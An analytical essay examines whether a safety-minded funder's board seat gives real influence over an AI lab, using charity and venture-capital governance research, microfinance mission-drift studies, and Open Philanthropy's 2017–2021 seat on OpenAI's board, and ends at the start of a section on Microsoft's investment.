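The Draper Richards Kaplan Foundation, which backs new charities, at first had no firm policy of taking board seats but later adopted one. *Fund Helps Build the Boards of Grantee Organizations* (Wallace, 2012) reports the explanation of the foundation's executive director, Jenny Shilling Stein. Without a seat, the foundation heard only the final decision after a grantee's board had debated an important question. If Stein then disagreed, the objection came from outside and sounded like an order from the "big, bad funder". As a board member, Stein was one of eight voices and could object before the board decided.

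This is close to the main argument for giving a safety funder a seat, that outsiders hear of decisions too late. The foundation also had an unusually clear plan for what would remain after its employee left a board. The employee serves on each board only for the three years of the grant. At Kiva, a charity that connects lenders with small businesses in poor countries, Stein spent the first year leading jobs such as reviewing executive pay and overseeing an audit, each with another board member assisting. In the second year, that member led and Stein assisted. By the third, the member was doing the job with a different colleague.

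That is one way for influence to outlast a board seat without a nomination right or further money. A safety funder's director could do something similar by teaching other directors to question test results. This works only if those directors stay on the board and still care about the subject. Wallace's account, which rests on Stein's, does not cover what happened on the boards after the foundation left.

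Some funders say that a board seat also improves their own behavior. Kim Smith, then president of NewSchools, told the Chronicle in 2000 that committing to serve on a grantee's board made the fund take its decisions more seriously. That may well be true, but a seat could improve the funder's thinking in this way, and so pass the easier of Open Philanthropy's two tests, without changing anything at the grantee.

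Another argument for board seats is that funders will influence grantees even without them. Smith had watched youth development programs turn into pregnancy prevention programs because that was what funders would pay for. Some in the field argue that it is healthier for a funder to make suggestions at a board meeting, where other directors can argue back, than in private to an executive director who depends on the next grant.

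The experience of New Leaders for New Schools, which trains school principals, gives this argument some support. Representatives of both NewSchools and New Profit sat on its board. The charity had struggled with conflicting advice from its funders until it set up a solid board. Another funder pushed for rapid expansion, but the charity chose to concentrate on three metropolitan areas. Its chief executive, Jon Schnur, advised other charities to find at least two venture funders so that no single one could drive decisions. For a grantee, then, having directors from several funders can be safer than having a director from only one. If an AI lab followed the same advice, it would also limit the influence of a lone safety funder.

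Other funders stay off boards on principle. Candid's *Should a Foundation Have a Seat on the Board?*, a guide for grantmakers, notes that some prohibit their staff from joining the board of any organization they support, because a director's duties to the charity may conflict with the grantmaker's job. One corporate funder said the organization belongs to the people who run it, and they have to take responsibility for it. Paul Shoemaker ran Social Venture Partners, a Seattle group whose donors also volunteer their skills. Shoemaker thought a seat would make it harder to build trust, since a board hires and fires the executive director. Henry Allen of the Hyams Foundation in Boston objected to the idea that giving money entitles anyone to a seat.

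A coordinator of venture philanthropists took a middle position, telling Candid that funders should never require a seat but should accept one if the charity asks. This protects the relationship but leaves the decision with the grantee. A reckless charity, where the seat would matter most, would be less likely to ask than a careful one. Candid also describes funders who take part in board activities without full membership, much as a board observer does.

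A director appointed by a funder may have more influence than intended. One grantmaker who had sat on several boards told Candid that a charity's staff will spend time following up a casual remark that the funder may have forgotten. A lab could easily waste time in the same way on something the director never thought important.

Finally, serving on a board takes time and relevant knowledge. In *Funders on Your Board?*, Cohen (2010) recalled a conference session at which Social Venture Partners investors said they found it hard to keep turning up because they had jobs of their own, and that their business knowledge was often little help with stubborn social problems. They often learned more from the charities than the charities learned from them. Cohen thought the Omidyar Network, a funder that routinely takes board seats, might do better because it uses its own staff. A safety funder has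 an advantage if its director already understands AI, but that person still has to find the time.

### Charities that need the money

The recipients of this funding are very different from a leading AI lab. EVPA (2020) surveyed 112 funders, and Pioneers Post's *Institutional investors and recycled returns play growing role in €6bn impact funds* (2021) reported that 68% of those surveyed put less than €500,000 into the average organization they backed, and 43% backed organizations that could never support themselves. In Letts and Ryan's study, a grant could make up as much as 55% of a charity's budget.

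Funders have used this dependence. By 2003, Social Venture Partners in Seattle had ended three or four grants early because the charities resisted working with it on strategy. Shoemaker said the charities had wanted the money without the rest of the arrangement. A lab with customers and large investors could also want only the money, and could lose very little if the funder withdrew.

But even small charities sometimes refuse a funder's advice. The Institute for Community Leadership, which teaches students leadership through poetry, worked with the same funder on strategy for more than a year. It first accepted the advice to expand and earn more of its own income, then decided growth would harm its workshops. The funder was disappointed but kept giving it money for another 18 months. If a charity that depends on grants can turn down its funder's main recommendation, a lab should find it even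 easier to do so.

The comparison fit better when OpenAI was a young nonprofit than it does now. Even then, OpenAI had other wealthy backers, and if Hoffman was right that the funder's endorsement mattered more than its cash, the threat to stop funding was weak from the start.

None of these studies can show how much of a funder's influence came from a board seat. That would require comparing similar grantees with and without a funder on the board, but funders do not choose which boards to join at random. They may favor their most promising grantees or those in trouble, and either would bias the comparison. Draper Richards Kaplan's change of policy offered a better opportunity, because its earlier grantees could have served as a rough comparison group for the later ones.

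The surveys could also understate the influence a board seat gives, because they cover routine monitoring. In a survey like Scarlata's, a director who did little for nine years and then cast the deciding vote on a chief executive would look much like one who never had any influence.

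## Statistical and field studies of board control and mission drift

Surveys record what funders and grantees believe a board seat did. Statistical studies can compare organizations by who sat on their boards, and field studies can follow an organization as its purpose shifts. The best data come from venture capital, because thousands of startups have given board seats to their investors.

### How investors gain control of startup boards

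Ewens and Malenko (2020), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, traced the boards of 7,780 American startups that raised money between 2002 and 2017. Commercial databases often leave out founders and managers who sit on boards, so Ewens and Malenko combined one such database with the forms startups file with the US securities regulator when they sell shares privately. They sorted the remaining directors by hand, and counted directors as independent if they had no tie to the investors and were neither founders nor employees.

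Over a startup's life, the average board had 4.5 members: about two investors, 1.7 executives and 0.8 independents. After the first round of venture capital, founders and their fellow executives controlled 48% of boards and investors controlled 20%. Neither side controlled the remaining 32%, where independent directors usually held the deciding vote. In the second round, the typical startup added an investor and an independent, which left two executives, two investors and one independent. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards.

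Control usually passed from founders to a divided board and then to investors. When founders lost control, the board became divided 71% of the time. When a divided board changed, control went to investors 85% of the time.

Ewens and Malenko think the independent director mainly mediates between a startup's investors and its executives. A startup that wanted only advice could make the person a non-voting board observer. The evidence they give is that these directors are more common where the two sides have reason to fear each other. An independent director with the deciding vote was 19% more likely when one of the first investors had a record of replacing chief executives, and less likely when an investor had backed the same founder or chief executive before.

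This fits the prediction that a lone director matters most on a divided board, though the data cover only who held the deciding vote, not how they used it. Unlike a mediator, a safety funder's director also has a goal of their own. If a lab's managers and investors disagree about selling the company, each side needs the director's vote, and the director might get something for safety in return. If they agree that the lab should move faster, neither side needs that vote.

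Founders' shares shrink as they sell stock, which explains part of the shift to investor control, but bargaining power also matters. Among startups that raised their first money in 2003, investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round, compared with about 25% for those that started in 2013. Investors had more money to place by then, so founders could hold out for better terms.

Ewens and Malenko studied how investor control of startup boards changed after Amazon introduced cloud computing in 2006, which spared internet startups the cost of buying their own servers. Investor control became less likely in the industries that benefited most, relative to other industries. This supports the worry that a lab will have less reason to keep donors on its board as other money replaces theirs.

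*Venture Capitalists and the Oversight of Private Firms* (Lerner 1995) found that the number of venture capitalists on a startup's board rises around the time the chief executive changes, while the number of other outsiders stays the same. Investors located near the company were also more likely to serve as directors, presumably because nearby companies are easier to oversee. The timing shows that investors step in when a company most needs oversight, but not whether the new directors pushed the chief executive out or came to help after the departure.

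Ewens and Malenko cite a 2004 study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg in which investor control of the board predicted interventions such as replacing the chief executive. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2017) estimates the effect of replacement itself, using policy changes that made replacement more or less likely for reasons unrelated to a particular startup's prospects. Replacing founders raised the chance of a stock market listing or an attractive sale, and seemed to help more when the founder then left the company altogether.

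Investor-controlled boards probably do change who runs a company. This has real consequences, but they are financial. The studies of control also group a startup's investors together, so they provide little evidence of what one investor gains from one seat.

### What investors hold besides seats

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, examined the contracts for 213 investment rounds in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. The contracts came from 14 venture capital firms that already had a relationship with the two economists. These firms were probably better than average, so the contracts show what skilled investors ask for.

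These contracts allocate board seats, shareholder votes and claims on the company's value separately, and some of these allocations can change with events. Investors typically held claims on about half the company's value, founders on 30% and everyone else on 20%. The table shows how often each side had a majority of board seats or shareholder votes.

| Who has a majority | Board seats at the time of the deal | Board seats if the company does badly | Votes if managers meet their targets | Votes if managers miss them |
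|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 25% | 36% | 53% | 69% |
| Founders | 14% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| Neither | 61% | 52% | 24% | 19% |

Investors were about twice as likely to have a majority of the votes as a majority of the board seats. In 79% of the rounds, they could also demand their money back, typically after five years. If the company could not pay, about a third of those contracts gave them control of the board, the right to sell the company, or both. Almost 95% of the rounds had anti-dilution protection, which was much rarer among the philanthropic funds in Scarlata's survey.

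An investor can also refuse to provide more money. Berlin (1998) explains in *That Thing Venture Capitalists Do* that venture capitalists pay in stages, giving the startup just enough to reach its next goal. If it falls short, they may demand a larger share of the company, replace its managers or stop paying. Most startups in Ewens and Malenko's data raised money about every 1.6 years, and the parties almost always negotiate board seats at the same time, so an investor has frequent chances to ask for a seat again.

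A grantmaker usually has none of these rights, and it takes no part in the next funding round unless it makes another grant. Its board seat may be nearly its only formal power. The success of investors' directors is therefore weak evidence that a grantmaker's director would do as well.

Investors also work harder as directors than most nonprofit directors do. In Berlin's sketch of a typical venture capitalist, the partner responsible for a startup visits it about 20 times a year and spends 110 hours in contact with its managers. A grantmaker could match those hours without owning shares, and it would probably learn much more than a director who attends only quarterly meetings.

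Still, board seats give investors powers that their other rights do not. Ewens and Malenko point out that a veto lets investors stop a sale, but only the board can start one or dismiss the chief executive. They cite Broughman and Fried's research on startup sales. When investors lacked control of the board, ordinary shareholders were more likely to receive something before the investors' prior claims had been met in full, apparently because investors were paying for the other directors' support.

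A veto would be enough for a safety funder to stop a dangerous release, but the funder needs a board majority to replace a reckless chief executive or start a large safety program.

The contracts also bear on the idea, drawn from Aghion and Bolton's model, that control should shift when something goes wrong. About 18% of the rounds gave investors control of the board if the company did badly, usually by missing a dividend or failing to buy back the investors' shares. Only one contract made board control depend on financial performance, and none made it depend on anything nonfinancial. Almost 9% of the rounds tied some other right, such as a share of the company or the release of more money, to a nonfinancial goal.

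Experienced investors therefore write contracts about nonfinancial events, but seem reluctant to transfer control of a board because of one. A clause that gave a funder control after an alarming safety test would go further than any contract in this sample.

A deeper problem with copying venture capital is that investors gain power when the company does badly and give most of it up when it does very well. In 95% of the rounds, their preferred shares would convert to common shares if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price they had paid. Investors can accept this because they profit from the company's success. A safety funder has more to fear as a lab succeeds, so under the same terms the funder would lose power just when the lab's decisions matter most.

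### Donors on nonprofit boards

Too few grantmakers have put directors on AI labs' boards for anyone to study the practice statistically. The closest evidence comes from studies of donors on the boards of ordinary nonprofits and of microfinance institutions, which make small loans to poor people.

In *Board Composition, Committees, and Organizational Efficiency* (2003), Callen, Klein and Tinkelman found that nonprofits with major donors on their boards tended to score better on measures of efficiency. Fama and Jensen's theory would predict this if donors join boards to watch over their money. But Callen and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the donors caused the difference.

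Such a pattern could arise even if donors had no influence. Suppose there are 100 charities, half of them well run. Donors like to be associated with success, so they join the boards of 40 of the well-run charities and only 10 of the badly run ones, and then do nothing. Of the 50 charities with donors on the board, 80% are well run. Of the other 50, only 20% are. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a large difference that the donors did not cause.

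The cause could also be something else, such as an able executive director, that both attracts donors and improves efficiency. Or a charity with donors on its board may take more care to make its accounts look lean.

Studies of microfinance have conflicting findings. In *Boards in microfinance institutions*, Mori and Mersland (2011) used rating agencies' reports on 379 lenders in 73 countries and found that lenders with donors on the board had better social and financial results. These lenders also had smaller boards and were less likely to have the chief executive as chair. Mori and Mersland read this as a sign that donors care about monitoring.

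They tried to establish causation using instrumental variables, which are factors that help explain whether a donor sits on the board but should have no separate effect on results. Such factors are hard to find. They also had only one record of each board and assumed it stayed the same for up to five years, so they could not show what changed at a lender when a donor arrived or left.

Hartarska and Mersland (2012), in *Which Governance Mechanisms Promote Efficiency in Reaching Poor Clients?*, also studied rated lenders, but measured how cheaply each one reached many clients. By that measure, having donors on the board was "not beneficial". Lenders were less efficient when the chief executive chaired the board or when insiders held more of the seats. Efficiency rose as boards grew to nine members and fell beyond that.

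Roy Mersland worked on both studies, so the disagreement probably comes more from measures and methods than from the researchers' outlook. Valentina Hartarska's earlier study of lenders in Eastern Europe linked donors to better social results. Together, the three studies don't support a confident claim in either direction.

A donor from abroad may also know too little about local conditions. *Performance and governance in microfinance institutions* (Mersland and Strøm, 2008) found that lenders did better financially with local directors than with international ones. If local knowledge is the reason, a safety funder should worry less about its director's loyalty and more about whether the director understands how the lab works.

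Donors on nonprofit boards may have less influence than they could because boards use them to raise money rather than to oversee management. In *Does the Structure and Composition of the Board Matter?*, O'Regan studied nonprofits in New York City and found some evidence that executive directors use their power to push boards toward fundraising and away from monitoring. In *Non-Profit Organizations Should Prioritize Governance in Board Selection Decisions*, Grunwald and Isaacs (2023) criticize nonprofits for often choosing directors for their donations instead of their skill at governance. An AI lab that accepts a director to get a grant is choosing in much the same way, and it may not expect the director to ask many questions.

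The most careful recent study looks at business executives, who may or may not be donors. In *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, Wang and Elfenbein (2026) followed 5,442 American nonprofits that added at least one executive to their boards after two or more years without any. They compared each with similar nonprofits that added new directors in the same year but never had a business executive on the board. Both groups had new directors, so the comparison separates the effect of adding an executive from the effect of adding any new director.

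Contributions rose by about 12% relative to the comparison group, and income from services rose too, especially after a senior executive arrived. Spending on programs and the pay of top employees also increased. The wording of mission statements changed modestly.

This is better evidence than data from a single point in time, but it is not conclusive. A nonprofit that has already decided to expand may recruit an executive to help, and its past accounts would not show those plans. Wang and Elfenbein also measured money and wording rather than whether the nonprofits did more good.

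Random assignment would settle the question of cause, and Wang and Elfenbein cite an experiment in which stronger governance made nonprofit healthcare providers more efficient and improved their social impact. But the experiment changed incentives and auditing rather than board membership, so it gives a funder some reason to think that audits work but no particular reason to ask for a board seat.

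None of these studies measures whether a director can get an organization to turn down money or prestige for the sake of its purpose, which is what safety funders care about most. A donor could make a charity thriftier for 20 years without ever having to persuade it to turn down either.

### Mission drift at microfinance lenders

Microfinance comes closer to such a test. Many lenders began as charities and later became banks or took money from investors. Mission drift also shows up in their accounts. Large loans are more profitable because they cost little more to administer than small ones, and the people who take them tend to be less poor. A lender whose average loan grows may therefore be leaving its original clients behind.

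*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) examines how an organization's business can crowd out its social mission. Some organizations, such as microfinance lenders, sell to the people they exist to help, while others sell to one group to help another. The risk is greater for the second kind because customers keep paying even when the intended beneficiaries get nothing. The paper argues that boards should hold managers to account for social as well as financial results, but it is conceptual and doesn't test whether boards with particular members do this better.

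A commercial AI lab sells to businesses and subscribers, but its caution benefits everyone, including people who have never used its products. If Ebrahim and colleagues are right, a lab should drift from its mission more easily than a microfinance lender.

The best-known field study suggests that staff can matter more than directors. In *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010), Battilana and Dorado compared BancoSol and Caja Los Andes, two Bolivian commercial lenders that grew out of nonprofits. BancoSol hired people from banking and from social work, and the two groups fought badly enough to damage the business. Los Andes mostly hired people with little experience in either field and trained them in its own way of working, which largely avoided the conflict. Battilana and Dorado attribute the difference to hiring and training, and board composition plays little part in their account.

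The case of Compartamos, a Mexican lender, suggests that a mission-minded majority may not prevent mission drift. Compartamos started as a nonprofit, became a company and sold shares to the public in 2007. Richard Rosenberg discussed the sale in *CGAP Reflections on the Compartamos Initial Public Offering* (2007), written for a group of development funders based at the World Bank. Before the sale, the founding nonprofit, the American charity Accion and the World Bank's investment arm held about two-thirds of the shares. Together they could have outvoted the private owners and insisted on lower interest rates. Poor borrowers nonetheless went on paying very high rates, and the owners made a fortune on paper.

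It is still debatable whether this was mission drift. Defenders of Compartamos said high profits let it grow quickly and reach far more poor people than a cheaper lender could have. The case matters for AI because directors who sincerely believe in the mission can conclude that it requires growth. An AI lab's directors can likewise tell themselves that they must build the most powerful systems to make them safe. A safety funder with a majority of the board would still depend on its directors' judgment about that argument.

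Statistical tests have found less drift than such stories suggest. Mersland and Strøm's *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010) used 11 years of data on rated lenders and found that the average loan had not grown across the industry. Lenders also had not shifted toward city customers or away from lending to groups. However, higher average profits and higher costs were both associated with larger loans, a possible sign of drift.

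Mori and Mersland provide the closest evidence on board composition, which was not the focus of that test. They found that lenders with creditors or donors on the board had better social results, which suggests that commercial funders do not always pull an organization away from its purpose. The finding could also mean that creditors prefer to lend to well-run organizations, and the same objection applies to the studies of donors.

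An industry average can also stay flat while one lender abandons the poor and another shifts toward serving them. In AI, one reckless lab could do great harm even if the average lab behaved well.

### "Amoral drift" in AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to protect their boards from shareholders who might want profit at the expense of safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that employees and suppliers pose a greater threat.

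The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were writing about listed companies. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because the bidder plans to make more money by polluting. Each shareholder may dislike pollution, but holds so few shares that selling them hardly affects the outcome. Shareholders therefore feel little responsibility and sell. Directors foresee this, so they have the company pollute anyway to keep the share price up and the bidder away. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value.

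OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held when the chapter appeared, so a hostile bidder could not simply buy up their shares. In the chapter's account, "superstakeholders" take the place of scattered shareholders. These are employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in future profits. They can stop the lab from operating, whereas an ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sue, sell or complain.

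A share sale for OpenAI's employees in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter suggests that staff with so much money at stake, along with Microsoft, left the board little choice but to take Sam Altman back in November 2023, though it "can only speculate" about what happened.

The studies of venture capital support one part of this argument. In Ewens and Malenko's data, investors lost control of boards as startups came to depend less on their money. If control goes to whoever supplies what the company can't easily get elsewhere, then at an AI lab it should go to researchers and owners of computing power. The evidence from the Bolivian lenders also supports the argument, since their success or failure depended on the people they hired. But the loan officers were fighting over how to do the job and, unlike some AI lab employees, didn't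 stand to make millions from a share sale.

The evidence gives less support to the claim that drift may be inevitable. Commercial money did not push the average microfinance lender away from the poor, at least by the usual measures. The chapter itself mentions research finding that companies owned or controlled by foundations tend to be profitable and can resist pressure for quick returns. Many of these companies are in Europe, and presumably few have depended on one supplier as heavily as OpenAI depended on Microsoft.

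The argument also relies heavily on one crisis that has other possible explanations. OpenAI's employees may have threatened to leave to protect their shares, but they may also have done so because they admired Altman, distrusted a board they hardly knew, or believed that the company could still do its job safely. Comparing how employees with little or no stock behaved with how those with a lot behaved would help distinguish these motives.

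Even a weaker version of the argument implies that a lone safety director has limited power. The director's vote can offset an investor's vote, but it can't stop a research team from resigning. The chapter also suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit board may have been too far from the company's daily work to anticipate how employees and Microsoft would react. A funder's director who spends time with staff would at least have a better idea of which decisions they would accept.

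The chapter's remedies are mostly financial. A lab could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measures it gains power over everyone's pay, so the chapter recommends an outside evaluator rather than the board. Such stock usually pays out after about three years, while some dangers may take far longer to appear.

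It also discusses two kinds of debt that would let a lab raise cash so it doesn't have to pay people in shares. The company does not have to repay the first kind if it meets its social goals. The second is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes everyone else's stake. Either would give a philanthropic funder a financial claim that outlasts any director. But few investors would accept such terms, and labs need a lot of capital. A careful lab would also have to compete for researchers with rivals that attach no such conditions to their pay.

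## The OpenAI seat, 2017 to 2021: its price and its use

Holden Karnofsky's time on OpenAI's board is the closest thing to a direct test of giving a safety funder a seat. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy when it recommended its $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, and he left the board in 2021 because of a conflict of interest. While he was on the board, OpenAI wrote a charter, set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

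### What the two sides agreed

According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI first asked it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. It would recommend $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended on this partnership, not on what the money would pay for.

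Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few labs that might build AI powerful enough to transform society, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fit that description. It hoped OpenAI would do more safety research, and that others would too once a leading lab had made the subject respectable. It also expected to learn about the field and get to know top researchers.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, more than twice as often as the typical venture capitalist in Berlin's sketch. He expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), close study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. This was a mild agenda for a lab that already did basic research and had begun hiring for safety. OpenAI's 2016 tax return, one of the court exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026),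 listed building a safety team among the year's accomplishments. The team therefore predated Karnofsky's seat, though he may have helped it grow.

When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them, but it expected new ones. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before publication, so it may leave out some of the funder's doubts.

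The seat had a weak legal footing. OpenAI's bylaws, included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's charity regulator, reserved no seat for a funder. The directors elected one another every year and could remove any director without giving a reason. The grant agreement may have promised a seat, and Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant secured one "for a few years", but that falls short of a permanent right to nominate a director.

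It is unclear when Karnofsky formally became a director. The form that the regulator received in August 2017, five months after the announcement, does not list him as one. The list may have been out of date, or OpenAI may have been slow with the paperwork. Civic Intelligence, a site that reproduces charities' tax filings, shows him as a director in OpenAI's 2018 return.

In November 2015, Sam Altman told his co-founder Elon Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. None of the section headings in the bylaws that OpenAI filed mentions such a rule. It would have made Karnofsky's seat more useful by guaranteeing him a vote on the releases that mattered most.

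### Was $30 million a lot?

Most of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers pledged at its launch never arrived, though people who called the seat cheap compared the grant with that full amount. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article about OpenAI's structure, gives the lab's own estimate that it received only about $130 million. According to notes that Greg Brockman, one of the founders, took on a conversation with Musk in late 2017, Musk complained that many of the people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. The notes appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

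The table compares the grant with several other sums. The annual percentages assume that OpenAI received $10 million in each calendar year.

| Compared with | Amount | Relative size of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges at OpenAI's launch | about $1 billion | 3% |
| Pledged money that arrived | about $130 million | 23% |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2017 | about $33 million | 30% of the year's total |
| Contributions to OpenAI in 2018 | $49.9 million | 20% of the year's total |
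| Microsoft's investment in 2019 | $1 billion | 3% |

Open Philanthropy's grant was a large part of OpenAI's income in its first two years. A threat not to renew it would have had some force in 2017, especially after Musk paused a $5 million quarterly donation that August. By 2019 it would have had almost none, because Microsoft's investment equaled a hundred years of the grant's payments.

The grant was also large for Open Philanthropy. Its next grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, was for $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). OpenAI got eight times as much over the same length of time. By Ben Hoffman's count in April 2017, the OpenAI grant exceeded all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined.

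### Hoffman's objection and the replies

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman inferred from the low price that OpenAI cared less about the money than about the funder's endorsement. Hoffman imagined that donors a year or so later would see Open Philanthropy supporting both OpenAI and the lab's natural critics, hear no public criticism from any of them, and conclude that the experts agreed OpenAI was a good bet for safety.

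One commenter on the post replied that OpenAI had famous founders, plenty of funding and all the recruits it wanted, so it hardly needed a grantmaker's endorsement. The lab might have been glad to give Karnofsky a seat for free, and might have charged for it only so it could turn other organizations away. Another commenter suggested that a $1 billion pledge was not the same as having the money, and that $30 million might matter a great deal.

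The tax returns support the second commenter and undercut Hoffman's premise that OpenAI had little use for the money. But Hoffman had already argued that if the grant did make a real difference to OpenAI's budget, Open Philanthropy was helping to scale up a lab that he thought made AI more dangerous. The tax returns make this objection stronger than the one in the post's title.

Defenders of the grant have two main replies. One is that young organizations often give board seats to major early funders, and lose little by it when everyone gets along. The practice is normal for startups, which makes the deal look less strange, but it doesn't show what the seat was worth to either side.

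The other reply is that OpenAI would have gone ahead anyway. It had been operating for more than a year when the grant was announced. Without the money, it would probably have sought investors sooner or asked its existing donors for more, so the grant may even have delayed its turn to commercial investment. Critics answer that every expensive AI experiment has a small chance of an impressive result, and more money lets a lab run more of them before its funds run out.

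In 2018 OpenAI received about $50 million and ran a small deficit, so it spent roughly $51.5 million. At that rate, the entire grant would cover about seven months of spending. Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Without the grant, OpenAI would probably have had to raise money again months earlier, which would have been uncomfortable but would not have shut it down.

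Open Philanthropy's endorsement may still have led some people who trusted its judgment to take jobs at OpenAI, and their work could easily have been worth more to the lab than $30 million. Whether that was good depends on whether they mostly made OpenAI's systems safer or mostly made them arrive sooner. Comparing who applied before and after March 2017 would be a start, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

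### The first for-profit plan

The best evidence of Karnofsky trying to influence OpenAI dates from September 2017. The founders had been negotiating over a for-profit company, and the talks collapsed when Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, objected to giving Musk control of it. Two days later Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with the lab, emailed him an account of Altman's views, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of emails from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Zilis wrote that Altman had mentioned Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give substantially more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. She added that Karnofsky had not committed to anything and that Altman had suggested a figure of $100 million.

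This is weak evidence. Karnofsky's opinion reached Musk through both Altman and Zilis, and Altman, who was trying to calm a quarrel with the lab's biggest donor, had a reason to make the nonprofit's prospects sound good. Karnofsky apparently opposed the plan, but his opposition probably didn't cause it to fail, since the quarrel over Musk's control is enough to explain the failure.

If the email is accurate, though, Karnofsky was bargaining with the funder's money, in effect discussing a conditional grant that he could have offered without a seat. The seat may have helped him hear about the plan in time. Even $100 million was only 1% of the $10 billion that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever came to think they would need, so it could have postponed the question but not settled it.

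The founders were also divided at this point, which is when a lone director ought to matter most. Altman told Musk he was enthusiastic about staying a nonprofit, while Brockman and Sutskever still leaned toward a for-profit company, as OpenAI confirms. The published emails don't mention a board vote on this. In a message to Sutskever, Musk asked for the right to fill four board seats, but also said there was basically "never a real hardcore battle where an individual board vote is pivotal".

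### The 2018 charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter whose principles included long-term safety, broadly distributed benefits and a cooperative orientation. The lab also said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, to avoid a race in which safety might suffer. Open Philanthropy would have liked much of this. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) emphasizes a less cautious passage, which says the lab must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective.

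OpenAI's leaders had been moving toward the views in the safety passages before Karnofsky arrived, so those passages may not reflect his influence. Altman wrote in 2015 that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In January 2016 Sutskever proposed that the lab become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk agreed.

The public emails show Altman sending a draft of the charter to Musk, who had already left the board, and Musk replying that it sounded fine. They don't show whether Karnofsky received a draft, suggested changes or wrote any of it.

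If Karnofsky did shape the charter, he did it by persuasion. In March 2018 Zilis described Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, as a potential fifth director. The other four were probably Karnofsky and three OpenAI executives, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. If so, the executives had a majority with or without D'Angelo, and Karnofsky's vote could not have changed the result when they agreed. But they did not always agree. Six months earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment.

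### The capped-profit company

OpenAI's leaders kept looking for capital. In January 2018 they considered selling a digital currency to the public, but dropped the idea within weeks. Altman had reported many concerns among the safety team, Musk had opposed the idea, and Brockman said the founders had also moved against it. The emails show that the safety staff played a part in this decision, but do not mention Karnofsky.

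By March 2018 Altman was considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times the money put in. He sent Musk a draft term sheet in August, and the new company, OpenAI LP, was formed in September. OpenAI (2019) announced it the following March. Investors and employees could share in the profits up to a fixed multiple, and everything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

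The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, which had to put its charter duties first even if investors lost money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

The board had also grown to eight members: the three executives and five outsiders. Four of the outsiders were Karnofsky, D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. The fifth is listed as Sue Yoon in a draft of the announcement and as Zilis in the version now on OpenAI's website. The 2017 bylaws allowed no more than seven directors, so the board must have changed them.

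These changes gave Karnofsky more formal power than he probably had in 2018. Outsiders had the most weight when profit conflicted with the mission. If the three executives always voted together and the five outsiders voted independently, each outsider's Shapley-Shubik index, a measure of voting power, would be 1/10. If three directors held stakes and had to sit out a vote on payouts, the other five would each have an index of 1/5.

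A safety funder's director might well have pushed for rules like these, but so might a lawyer worried about the nonprofit's tax exemption. OpenAI says only that the board considered a new structure during 2018 and eventually approved this one. It does not say how individual directors voted or who proposed which terms.

Karnofsky had apparently objected to a for-profit company in 2017, but he was a director when OpenAI announced one in 2019. The public evidence fits several explanations. The other directors may have overruled him. He may have won the profit cap and the voting rules as concessions, in which case the seat achieved a lot. Or he may have decided, like the founders, that donations would never be enough.

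Karnofsky later warned about nonprofits moving assets to affiliates that their boards do not control, with a threshold of about a third of a nonprofit's valuable assets. The new company took over most of OpenAI's staff, but the board kept control of it, so the deal formally passes his test. The deal still exposed the board to pressure from investors and staff with money at stake.

OpenAI also warned in the announcement that it might revise the details of these terms as the world changed. According to *Non-profit motives*, a later rule change allowed the cap on investors' profits to rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double it in about four years. If Karnofsky did help set the cap, such increases could weaken that part of his influence.

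### Microsoft's first investment

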